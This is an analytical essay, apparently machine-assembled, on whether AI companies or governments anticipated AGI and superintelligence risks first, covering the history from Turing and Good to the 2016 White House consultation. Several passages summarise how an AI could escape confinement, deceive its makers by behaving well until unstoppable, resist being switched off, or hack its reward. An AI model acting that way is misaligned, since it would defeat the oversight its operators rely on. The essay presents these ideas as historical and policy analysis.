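# Do companies lead governments in anticipating the risks of AGI and superintelligence?

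## The claim and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does at least as well as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Several companies are trying to build such systems, and people in AI policy have long argued over whether those companies or the governments that might regulate them do more to anticipate the dangers. The Niskanen Center, a libertarian advocacy organisation in Washington, gave an early answer in July 2016. Its technology analyst Ryan Hagemann told the White House in *Public Interest Comment* (2016) that the private sector and leading technology entrepreneurs were "ahead of the curve" in thinking about some of the more serious implications of AGI and superintelligence.

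Hagemann was responding to a request for information issued that June by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on how the United States could best prepare for the future of AI. The White House (2016) reported 161 responses when it released them in September, and Hagemann's is number 111.

He claimed less than the phrase suggests. He was writing about thinking, and in the same paragraph he added that AGI and superintelligence were unlikely in the near term. He thought the most serious concerns about how autonomous systems make value-based choices were probably many decades off. His evidence was thin. He quoted OpenAI's description of itself as a non-profit research company working to benefit humanity, and in a footnote he cited a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on aligning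 advanced AI with human interests. Neither organisation was then a for-profit business. He argued that because private ventures were already dealing with the matter, regulators should "stand down for the time being" and treat doomsday scenarios with "dismissive skepticism".

Seven years later Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a much stronger version of the claim. In an interview broadcast on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 14 May 2023, he said, "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible." The programme posted the quote, and Fortune (2023) reproduced the post. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*, also quotes him as saying that there was no one in the government "who could get it right". Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* has "can" instead of "could", which doesn't change the meaning.

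Schmidt therefore wanted the existing companies to define "reasonable boundaries" and, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (Hetzner, 2023), to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom. He expected early government rules to be too restrictive. Five weeks before the broadcast, Fortune (2023) had quoted him making a milder claim, that a government response would be "clumsy" because very few people in government understood the technology.

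Others in the industry disagreed with Schmidt. Semafor contrasted his tone with that of Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and two days after the broadcast Altman asked the Senate for a new agency to license AI projects above a certain scale. Schmidt had also worked on the government side, as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, he credited governments with some progress. MeriTalk quoted him praising the "very sensible guidelines" in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries had agreed at the summit, though he thought the collective effort was still not enough.

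The claim is now mostly about how slowly governments move. Satariano and Kang argued this in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, published in The New York Times in September 2026 and also carried by The Indian Express. Drawing on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, they conclude that AI has made the gap between policymaking and technology "one of the widest ever", and that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI largely police themselves as a result. They list national politics, limited technical knowledge, geopolitical division and the fear of falling behind in a race among the causes. A United Nations panel had reached a similar view by July, when Moon (2026) covered its work in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

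Interviews like these are decent evidence that lawmakers feel outpaced, but they don't measure how ready the companies are. The article also reports that the European Commission proposed its AI Act in early 2021, about 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which fits poorly with the headline. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, called the law ahead of its time, but also said that when legislators adopted it, they could not conceive of what AI can now do.

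Hagemann and Schmidt treated the companies' head start as a reason for governments to hold back. Many of the people in the 2026 article now treat it as a reason for governments to hurry, and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have called for stronger government oversight. One can ask who anticipated what, and when, without settling that policy dispute.

### What the terms mean

The definition of AGI used here follows one that the US National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, adopted in 2016. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces the passage, which describes a "notional future AI system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. This is a standard of behaviour, so a system could meet it without being conscious or reasoning the way people do. Other definitions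 are stricter or looser, and a forecaster's date for AGI depends on the definition used, but Hagemann did not give one.

The definition of superintelligence also varies. *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, defines it as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. A system that outperformed every living scientist, strategist and programmer but wrote poor comedy would not meet this definition, though it would meet one that required only "nearly every field". Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, including existing AI. The government's AI testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, and in late November President Trump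 threatened to have the Securities and Exchange Commission make the name "Super Intelligence" mandatory. An American official who talks about super intelligence in late 2026 may therefore mean existing AI, such as chatbots.

A frontier developer is one of the few companies that build the most capable general AI models. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation today. Hagemann's "private sector" was a far wider group, so a finding about these three companies does not apply to every firm that sells or uses AI.

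Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop or correct it. This definition covers cases ranging from a software agent that does damage for a weekend before someone shuts it off to the outcome the science council described as dystopian, in which machines exceed humanity's ability to understand or control them. Stephen Smith, who answered the 2016 request for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, wrote that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous or semi-autonomous system. He singled out the difficulty that such systems can make decisions faster than people can monitor them, and on a much larger scale.

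### Earlier, better informed, better prepared

Saying that companies are "ahead of the curve" can mean at least three things: that they thought of the danger before governments did, that they understand it better, or that they are better prepared for it. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often prove one and then assert another.

Priority, or who described a risk first, is the easiest to check because it only requires comparing the dates of documents. It is also what Hagemann came closest to asserting. But being first is weak evidence of understanding, since a writer can describe runaway machines decades before anyone builds a capable one and know nothing about how real systems behave.

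Schmidt and Segal both make claims about understanding. Segal says the leading labs understand the technology they are building better than regulators do. This seems plausible, since the developers train the models and see the results before anyone else. As an example, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, told the New York Times reporters that she learned from Anthropic's own warning in April 2026 that the company considered its model Mythos too dangerous to release to the public. But understanding a danger takes more than understanding the model. It also takes knowledge of how a power grid fails or how an attacker chooses targets, and a government agency may know more about such matters than a software company. Testing the claim therefore means asking what each side knew about a particular danger at a particular date.

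The claim that companies are better prepared is the hardest to establish, and the one most often inferred from the other two. Segal infers from the labs' better understanding that governments may be unprepared for dramatic breakthroughs. That may well be right, but it does not follow that the labs are prepared, since a company can know exactly what its model does and still have no plan for responding if the model harms someone.

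Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 showed that people can name a risk without preparing for it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of those hearings, pairs Altman's fear that he and other developers might "cause significant harm to the world" with Senator Richard Blumenthal's belief that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. The study argues that neither man was willing to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power. This is a little unfair to Altman, who proposed a licensing agency that could take away a developer's licence. But nine days after proposing it, he warned that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's pending law. The company and the senator were about equal in naming the danger. Comparing how they prepared for it would require looking at what each did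 afterwards.

### Five levels of depth, and lead time

The comparisons in later sections use a five-level scale to keep these claims separate. The scale and its measure of lead time were made for this report, and another author could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. "Anticipation" here means recognising, forecasting, testing for or planning against a danger before it causes harm.

1. **Mention.** A body names the danger in public. One line in a speech is enough.
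2. **Reasoned account.** It explains how the harm would come about: what sort of system, what goes wrong, and why ordinary precautions might not catch it.
3. **Dated forecast or test.** It commits itself to something that events can contradict, such as a year, a probability by a given year, or the result of a trial on an actual model. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, belong here.
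4. **Written plan with triggers.** It states in advance what it will do if a defined thing happens. Developers' frontier safety frameworks, which tie stronger safeguards to defined levels of model capability, are meant to do this, and a law or an emergency plan can do it too.
5. **Costly action.** It gives up money, time or political support because of the danger, for instance by holding back a finished product or by enforcing a rule against an industry it would like to please.

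In the sentence Hagemann quoted, OpenAI promises to benefit humanity but mentions no danger, so that sentence alone does not reach level 1 on this scale. His other piece of evidence, MIRI's research agenda, is at level 2.

Lead time is the gap between the dates when two bodies first publicly reached the same level for the same danger. Suppose a company and a government both come to worry about AI systems that carry out cyberattacks. The dates in this table are invented.

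| Level | Company | Government | Who leads, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mention | March 2015 | March 2019 | Company, 4 years |
| 2. Reasoned account | June 2016 | December 2019 | Company, 3½ years |
| 3. Dated forecast or test | January 2021 | January 2022 | Company, 1 year |
| 4. Written plan with triggers | September 2024 | September 2022 | Government, 2 years |
| 5. Costly action | None by December 2026 | May 2024 | Government, at least 2½ years |

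The company raised the alarm four years before the government did, but the government had a plan two years before the company, so each could truthfully claim to have led. Averaging the rows would not give a useful number, because a sentence in a speech and a plan that tells people what to do are different things. The last row gives only a minimum, since the company may act later or never.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the EU passed it in 2024, and in 2026 the authorities are still putting it into effect, so anyone who measures a lead time against the Act has to state which of these events they are counting from. Draft laws also complicate the comparison. After Anthropic's warning about Mythos, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican colleague, quickly wrote a bill to require safety testing of AI models, but five months later it had not come to a vote. The bill is some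 evidence that two legislators anticipated the risks, but it doesn't show that Congress had a plan.

The levels also don't measure whether a body was right. A confident forecast that failed still counts as level 3, and a plan with vague triggers and no budget can count as level 4. The accuracy of forecasts and the quality of plans therefore have to be assessed separately.

### What the public record leaves out

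Lead time is measured from public dates, but both companies and governments withhold information. Governments classify work on security threats, so an intelligence agency may have tested a model or written a contingency plan years before any outsider hears of it. A little of this occasionally becomes public. In 2016 President Obama told *Wired* that his directive to his national security team was to worry more about near-term security concerns than about general AI, as MIRI noted at the time. His remark shows the team's priorities, but not what work, if any, it did on the longer-term question.

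The 2016 exercise excluded trade secrets by design. OSTP warned that it might post responses without change, so it asked respondents not to include proprietary business information. It also refused to consider responses over 2,000 words. The 161 responses therefore show what respondents were willing to publish in a few pages. They would not include a company's internal forecasts or worrying test results, so readers cannot tell whether a company kept such work private or had done none.

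Secrecy probably matters most for tests and plans and least at level 1, since public mentions are on the record. A gap of several years between first mentions is therefore stronger evidence than an equal gap between first tests.

Hindsight can also bias the comparison. Someone who searches old documents for early warnings will find those that came true and pass over the false alarms and the many papers that never raised the subject. MIRI's page on the 2016 responses is a mild example. It excerpts 14 of the 161, and MIRI disclosed that it had sampled those dealing with AI safety and long-term outcomes. A reader who knew only those 14 would think that AGI had dominated the responses, but the first entry in the official collection, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), opens with how to keep urban systems running. Hagemann's submission could look prescient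 or embarrassing depending on which sentence a later reader quoted. A partial remedy is to count failed predictions and documents that never raised the subject along with correct warnings, and to judge each document by what its author could have known at the time.

The last distortion comes from comparing only companies and governments. Academics and nonprofits may have been ahead of both, and it is easy to credit their work to whichever side one favours, as Hagemann did when he cited a MIRI paper in praise of the private sector. Some of the work was joint from the start. The Future of Humanity Institute, an academic research group, told the White House that it had worked with Google DeepMind on ways to interrupt an AI system that has an incentive to resist. Some people also work across sectors. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who told the New York Times reporters that there were "no adults in this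 room", works at the University of Cambridge and sits on an EU advisory board. OpenAI is the hardest to classify. It was a nonprofit when Hagemann cited it as proof of private foresight, and it is now one of the companies whose foresight is in question, so its publications have to be classified by what it was when they came out.

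## Who wrote about the danger first, up to 2015

Scientists were writing about machines that escape human control decades before anyone founded a company to build AGI, and the idea is older than the computer. A timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* by lukeprog (2012), the screen name of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the nonprofit now called MIRI, starts with an 1863 essay by the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler expected machines to replace humans as the dominant beings on the planet and wanted every machine destroyed. He reached level 1, a mention, knowing only Victorian machinery and nothing about how a thinking machine might work.

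### From Turing to Vinge

Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computing, raised the danger in his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. In the passage that lukeprog excerpts, Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and he expected them to take control at some stage. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of his remarks from 1951, that even if people could keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, they should "feel greatly humbled". Turing did not explain in either passage why cutting the power might fail, so these remarks are closer to level 1 than to a reasoned account.

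Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described how the danger could arise in a lecture on 17 December 1958, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The lecture was mostly about the brain and early neural networks, but near the end he supposed that someone builds a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and has it design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

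He also worried that the transition would be too fast. He suspected that an artificial brain would be of little use until it came close to a critical size, which would leave only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. He valued slower work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

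Good, who first set out the argument, was then a government scientist at the Royal Naval Scientific Service, and IBM sponsored and printed his lecture. Neither the Royal Navy nor IBM is known to have taken up the argument.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave the fullest early account of why ordinary precautions might fail. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article adapted from a December 1959 lecture, he rejected the common belief that a machine can only do what its makers put into it. His evidence was a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the effective control of their makers. The draughts program alone doesn't fully support this conclusion, since the programmer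 could still switch it off, but it did show that the programmer could not foresee its moves.

The rest of Wiener's argument applies even to machines that are no cleverer than people. Machines act faster than people can follow, so a person may understand what has gone wrong only when it is too late to intervene. To stop a machine, the operator needs information about what it is doing as well as a switch. Wiener compared an operator without that information to a patient whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he has no sense of where his limbs are.

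He added that a machine pursues the goal its makers wrote down, which may differ from the one they meant. He imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on a war game, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. His peacetime example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This is clearly level 2.

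Good returned to his explosion in talks in 1962 and 1963 and then in the paper that later writers cite most, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
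4. Those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step requires more explanation. By definition, the machine designs better than people do, so it can design a better machine than any that people could build. If people built it, it can therefore design a machine better than itself. The fourth step is weaker, because improvement can continue forever without becoming an explosion. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later gain is *r* times the one before. If *r* is one half, the gains add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never passes two units. The total approaches 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1 and grows without limit only when *r* is 1 or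 more. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but the five steps don't show that *r* is 1 or more.

Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage often drop the proviso about docility. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good said that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In 1965 Good advocated building the machine, though he saw a danger in it. His assistant Leslie Pendleton told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Elsewhere in his book, Barrat quotes a 1998 note in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

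Good at least kept working on the control problem. In a 1970 paper that lukeprog excerpts, he argued that being ready to cut the power would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and eventually replace them with robots. He called for an association to study the problem and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. His timing predictions were poor. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century.

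NASA, a public agency, published the next major account. Its author was Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. He had first published his idea of the "Singularity" in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He developed it for a March 1993 symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and the paper appeared in the proceedings. Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that technology would produce greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and that progress would then accelerate beyond hope of control. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome.

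His main addition was an argument that confining the machine would not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. For the same reason, he doubted that governments could stop such machines from being built. Even if they all understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it, he wrote, progress would continue, because a law against the machines would only ensure that someone else built them first.

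Vinge acknowledged that the Singularity might never come. If a single neuron did far more computing than most people believed, the computers of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. He also described a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines Corporation on how to build a machine that thinks. In his account, the participants argued about whether and when it could be done, not about what might go wrong.

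### The AI profession was sceptical

The first prominent warning from an industry executive came in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology posed a danger that earlier weapons did not, because they could copy themselves, and he wanted researchers to give up some lines of work altogether. His article is a level 2 account, published 41 years after Good's lecture. Joy acknowledged that a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had set him thinking and that he had also drawn on the roboticist Hans Moravec.

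Joy did not build an organisation around the problem, but others did. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for it. The founders at first hoped to bring superintelligence about sooner, but Yudkowsky soon decided that making it safe was the harder problem. Later, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the institute's stated aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, an idea they credited to Good. The institute later became MIRI, whose agenda Hagemann cited.

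Academics had joined in by then. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) recalls that his 2002 book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, called for educating the public about AI and putting its development under democratic control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

Most AI researchers were unconvinced of the danger. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel of leading AI researchers on the field's long-term future. The AAAI asked them to address the "myths and potential realities" of public anxieties. They worked in three groups, on long-term control, shorter-term problems, and law and ethics, and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975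 to discuss the risks of altering genes.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group on control suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on shorter-term challenges. The co-chairs saw only a limited parallel with the biologists of 1975, who had been dealing with a sudden breakthrough, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

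Still, the panel's members agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", a fair request given the gap in Good's fourth step. They were more worried about a narrower danger, malicious software that might learn about people and organisations over long periods and then carry out costly attacks in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but they recommended research on defences before criminals tried it. The panel therefore had a reasoned account of AI-assisted cyberattack in August 2009, even though it doubted the larger danger.

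In 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers thought superintelligence was unlikely. Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who co-chaired the panel, later explained in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk, that the warnings had come from outside AI and the panellists found them too alarmist. Five years later, he observed, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

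Horvitz had moved in the same direction by 2014. That year he persuaded Stanford University to host a study of AI's effects meant to last a hundred years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) proposed the loss of control of AI systems as one of the study's 18 topics and asked what research might make a dangerous superintelligence less likely. But he thought the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced, and he worried that premature anxiety might slow or stop important research.

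Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year and gave the older arguments their most systematic form. He argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A system that understood its situation might therefore behave well while weak and turn on its makers once they could no longer stop it, so good results in testing would be poor evidence of safety. Some of this had appeared in fiction long before. In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, which lukeprog's timeline includes, a program fakes its own death to gain power in secret.

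Entrepreneurs also disagreed about the danger. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015), chairman of Novamente, a company that worked on AGI, thought the book's fears were exaggerated. He read Bostrom as arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps restricting it to a small group of government-approved researchers.

### How the idea reached companies

The clearest link between these writers and a frontier developer is Shane Legg, who had worked for an earlier company of Goertzel's. His 2008 doctoral thesis in Switzerland, *Machine Super Intelligence*, is mostly a mathematical definition of intelligence, but it ends with a discussion of the dangers of a machine that exceeded people by that measure. Legg had therefore considered the danger as an academic researcher two years before he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In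 a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had started, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

DeepMind's early money came through the same circle. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had funded Yudkowsky's institute for several years when Hassabis and Legg met him around its Singularity Summit in 2010. His venture fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, became interested in the subject by reading Yudkowsky. He invested in DeepMind and helped found two nonprofits that study extreme risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States.

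When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the press reported that it had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee its use of the technology. This is evidence that DeepMind's founders took the danger seriously enough to bargain over it. But Google never published the board's membership or any rule for when the board would step in, so outsiders have no grounds for counting the agreement as level 4, a written plan with triggers.

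Elon Musk, another early investor in DeepMind, made the worry famous. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October, at MIT, he called AI probably the biggest existential threat and favoured some regulatory oversight, national or international. Musk was clearly passing on an argument he had read, and the policy he drew from it was the opposite of the one Hagemann would draw two years later.

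In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. Musk, Horvitz, Selman and DeepMind's founders signed it alongside many academics. The letter is mild, praising the potential benefits of AI and calling for research on how to avoid its pitfalls. The accompanying research agenda cites the AAAI panel as a precedent. Musk then pledged $10 million for safety research, which was more plausibly a costly action than anything he had said.

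OpenAI grew out of the same concern and out of rivalry with Google. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book on the subject. In May he told Musk in an email, which became public years later through a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be better for someone other than Google to get there first. They and others announced OpenAI in December as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. Besides the sentence that Hagemann quoted, the announcement acknowledged how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it badly. That puts OpenAI at level 1 from its first day. The pledges are harder to classify, because the founders meant to reduce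 the danger from AI by building it themselves.

### What governments published

The best-known American document before 2016 that touches on the subject is *Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner Than You Think*, a study issued by the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress in March 2007. In a short passage on the singularity, the committee's staff described intelligent machines that begin to make discoveries too complex for humans. This is Good's mechanism, but the staff hardly warned about it. They presented it mostly as a promise, since they also listed the assumption that technology would solve scarcity, ill health and environmental damage.

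By then Congress had given up its main source of such studies. It had created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the consequences of new technology, and stopped funding it in 1995. The office's remit included AI, which was a case study in its 1985 report on information technology research. The closure may help explain why Congress said so little about superintelligence over the next twenty years, but not why it said so little in the decades before, when the office was open and Good's paper was already well known among specialists.

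In November 2014, the British government's chief scientific adviser published an annual report on innovation and risk. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote a chapter on threats to human survival from new technologies, including AI. The government published this reasoned account by outsiders without adopting it as policy, as NASA had done with Vinge's.

The Pentagon went further on a narrower problem, autonomous weapons. A directive of November 2012 required that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over these weapons' use of force. It also required testing to reduce the chance of a weapon attacking the wrong target, and senior officials had to approve certain kinds before development and again before use. The directive gave the Pentagon a written plan, with triggers, for autonomous weapons but not for AGI. It came before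 Google bought DeepMind and before OpenAI existed.

The evidence that governments produced nothing more is weak. lukeprog's timeline contains no official report, but it stops in 1993, lists mostly works in English, and was compiled by an advocate looking for new arguments. The comparison here uses such published histories, the original texts and a few well-known official reports. It did not include a search of congressional hearings, the full catalogue of the Office of Technology Assessment, intelligence forecasts, classified files, or Soviet, Japanese and Chinese records, any of which could contain an earlier official warning.

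### Authors, adopters and funders

Technology entrepreneurs mostly adopted and funded the idea early rather than originating it. By 1993, the mathematicians Good, Wiener and Vinge had already written about the intelligence explosion, objectives that produce unintended results, and the failure of off switches and confinement. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk later provided money when few others were funding this work. Without it, Yudkowsky's institute might not have lasted long enough to influence anyone.

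There are exceptions. Kurzweil had founded several companies before he wrote the books that set Joy thinking, so the best-known optimistic account came from an entrepreneur. Joy made his own argument about self-replication. Legg wrote his thesis before he founded DeepMind, so one could count him as an author who became an entrepreneur.

Individuals in industry wrote about the danger long before governments did. Joy published his reasoned account in April 2000, more than 14 years before the British chief scientific adviser printed one and 16 years before the White House issued a report on AI in October 2016. The lead mostly disappears if we compare only what institutions published in their own name. OpenAI's announcement came only ten months before the White House report, and if the 2007 nanotechnology study counts as a mention, a committee of Congress was eight years ahead of OpenAI.

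## What companies told the White House in 2016, and how governments answered up to 2023

In the summer of 2016, companies, academics and nonprofits answered the same questions from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), so their answers are easier to compare than most statements about AI from that time. OSTP asked about eleven topics, including safety and control, and wanted responses by 22 July, less than four weeks after it published the request.

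A respondent's silence on a topic is weak evidence, because nobody had to cover all eleven topics. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked respondents only to number the questions they answered. A company may have had views on superintelligence but used its 2,000 words to discuss something else. The numbering does show which topics some respondents chose. Skymind, which made machine-learning software, chose four. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, chose two, and the Internet Association, which spoke for almost 40 companies, chose five. None of the three chose safety and control.

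### What the companies wrote

The table places 12 companies and business groups on the five-level scale, counting only what they wrote about AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. A respondent that raised such a fear only to reject it gets no level. The levels for Boeing, GoodAI, Google and OpenAI are minimums because they are based only on the passages that MIRI excerpted.

| Respondent | On AGI, superintelligence or loss of control | Level |
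|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Nothing | None |
| Skymind | Nothing | None |
| Software & Information Industry Association | Nothing | None |
| Internet Association | Only that AI is "not a science fiction technology" | None |
| Engine | Speculation about sentient machines should not hold back ordinary AI | None (rejects the fear) |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Fears of rogue AI misunderstand what AI is | None (rejects the fear) |
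| Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy and defence contractor | Fear of "killer robots" is hysteria, but a system with too narrow a goal may teach itself bad behaviour | 1 |
| Google | Errors will emerge, and engineering research on safety can address them | At least 1 |
| GoodAI, a Czech company working on AGI | Teaching an AGI in small steps would make it more predictable and help to align its values | At least 1 |
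| OpenAI | Society should fund research on aligning AI with people's values before serious problems occur | At least 1 |
| Boeing | AGI has doubtful benefits and ominous consequences | At least 1 |
| X, Google's former research lab for ambitious projects | Five ways in which a system could do harm by accident | 2, for accidents only |

Facebook described its products, forecast large economic gains and asked for "light-touch" regulation. The only hazards it mentioned were security and privacy questions. The Software & Information Industry Association wrote at length about jobs, discrimination and personalised pricing, and concluded that the country needed more AI. IBM described AI as augmenting human intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence*, the company's summary of its response. WRAL TechWire, a technology news site, quotes IBM researchers on a "partnership between people and machines".

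The US Chamber of Commerce rejected the danger, arguing that fears of rogue AI depend on machines becoming sentient and acquiring a will of their own. But Wiener's 1960 argument does not depend on that. Nate Soares restated it in MIRI's response, writing that advanced systems may pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differ from what people intended. The Chamber also praised companies "like Google" for setting up AI ethics boards, although Google had disclosed almost nothing about its own.

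Three people in industry took the subject more seriously, and they worried about different things. Ian Goodfellow, a prominent machine-learning researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "over the very long term" it would be important to build systems that learn what people want without needing specific rules. He asked for public money so that researchers could start early. His request casts doubt on Hagemann's claim, in the same consultation, that the private sector had the problem under control.

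Alex Kozak of X endorsed the research agenda in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper published that June, and briefly explained its five problems:

- **Side effects.** A system disturbs its surroundings while pursuing its goal.
- **Reward hacking.** A system finds a way to score well without doing the job, like a cleaning robot that covers up a mess.
- **Scalable oversight.** People can't check everything a system does, so it has to behave well with little supervision.
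- **Safe exploration.** A system that learns by trial and error has to avoid trying anything disastrous.
- **Distributional shift.** A system meets conditions unlike those it trained on and has to cope.

These are reasoned accounts of how AI could do harm, but Kozak presented them as guidance for making better products and did not connect them with AGI. He described the paper as the work of Google researchers "and others in the industry", although two of its six authors were at Stanford and Berkeley. This was another case of a company crediting industry with work that academics had helped write.

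Manuel Beltran of Boeing was the most pessimistic. He opposed impeding narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, but called for long-term engagement on whether it was ethical to pursue AGI at all. His most developed argument was about brain emulation, which means copying a human mind into software. He expected the smartest, richest and most powerful people to use it to act in many places at once while remaining as biased and self-serving as before, and he thought this might do more harm than a superintelligence.

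The companies disagreed about regulation as well as risks. Engine argued that because many AI systems improve through use, restricting them could slow the development of safety measures. Booz Allen Hamilton thought complex regulation was unworkable and blamed "tech billionaires" and the media for the public's fears. But it also suggested approval mechanisms for AI research like those for experiments on human subjects, which would have been a heavy burden for most of the other companies in the table.

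### What academics and nonprofits wrote

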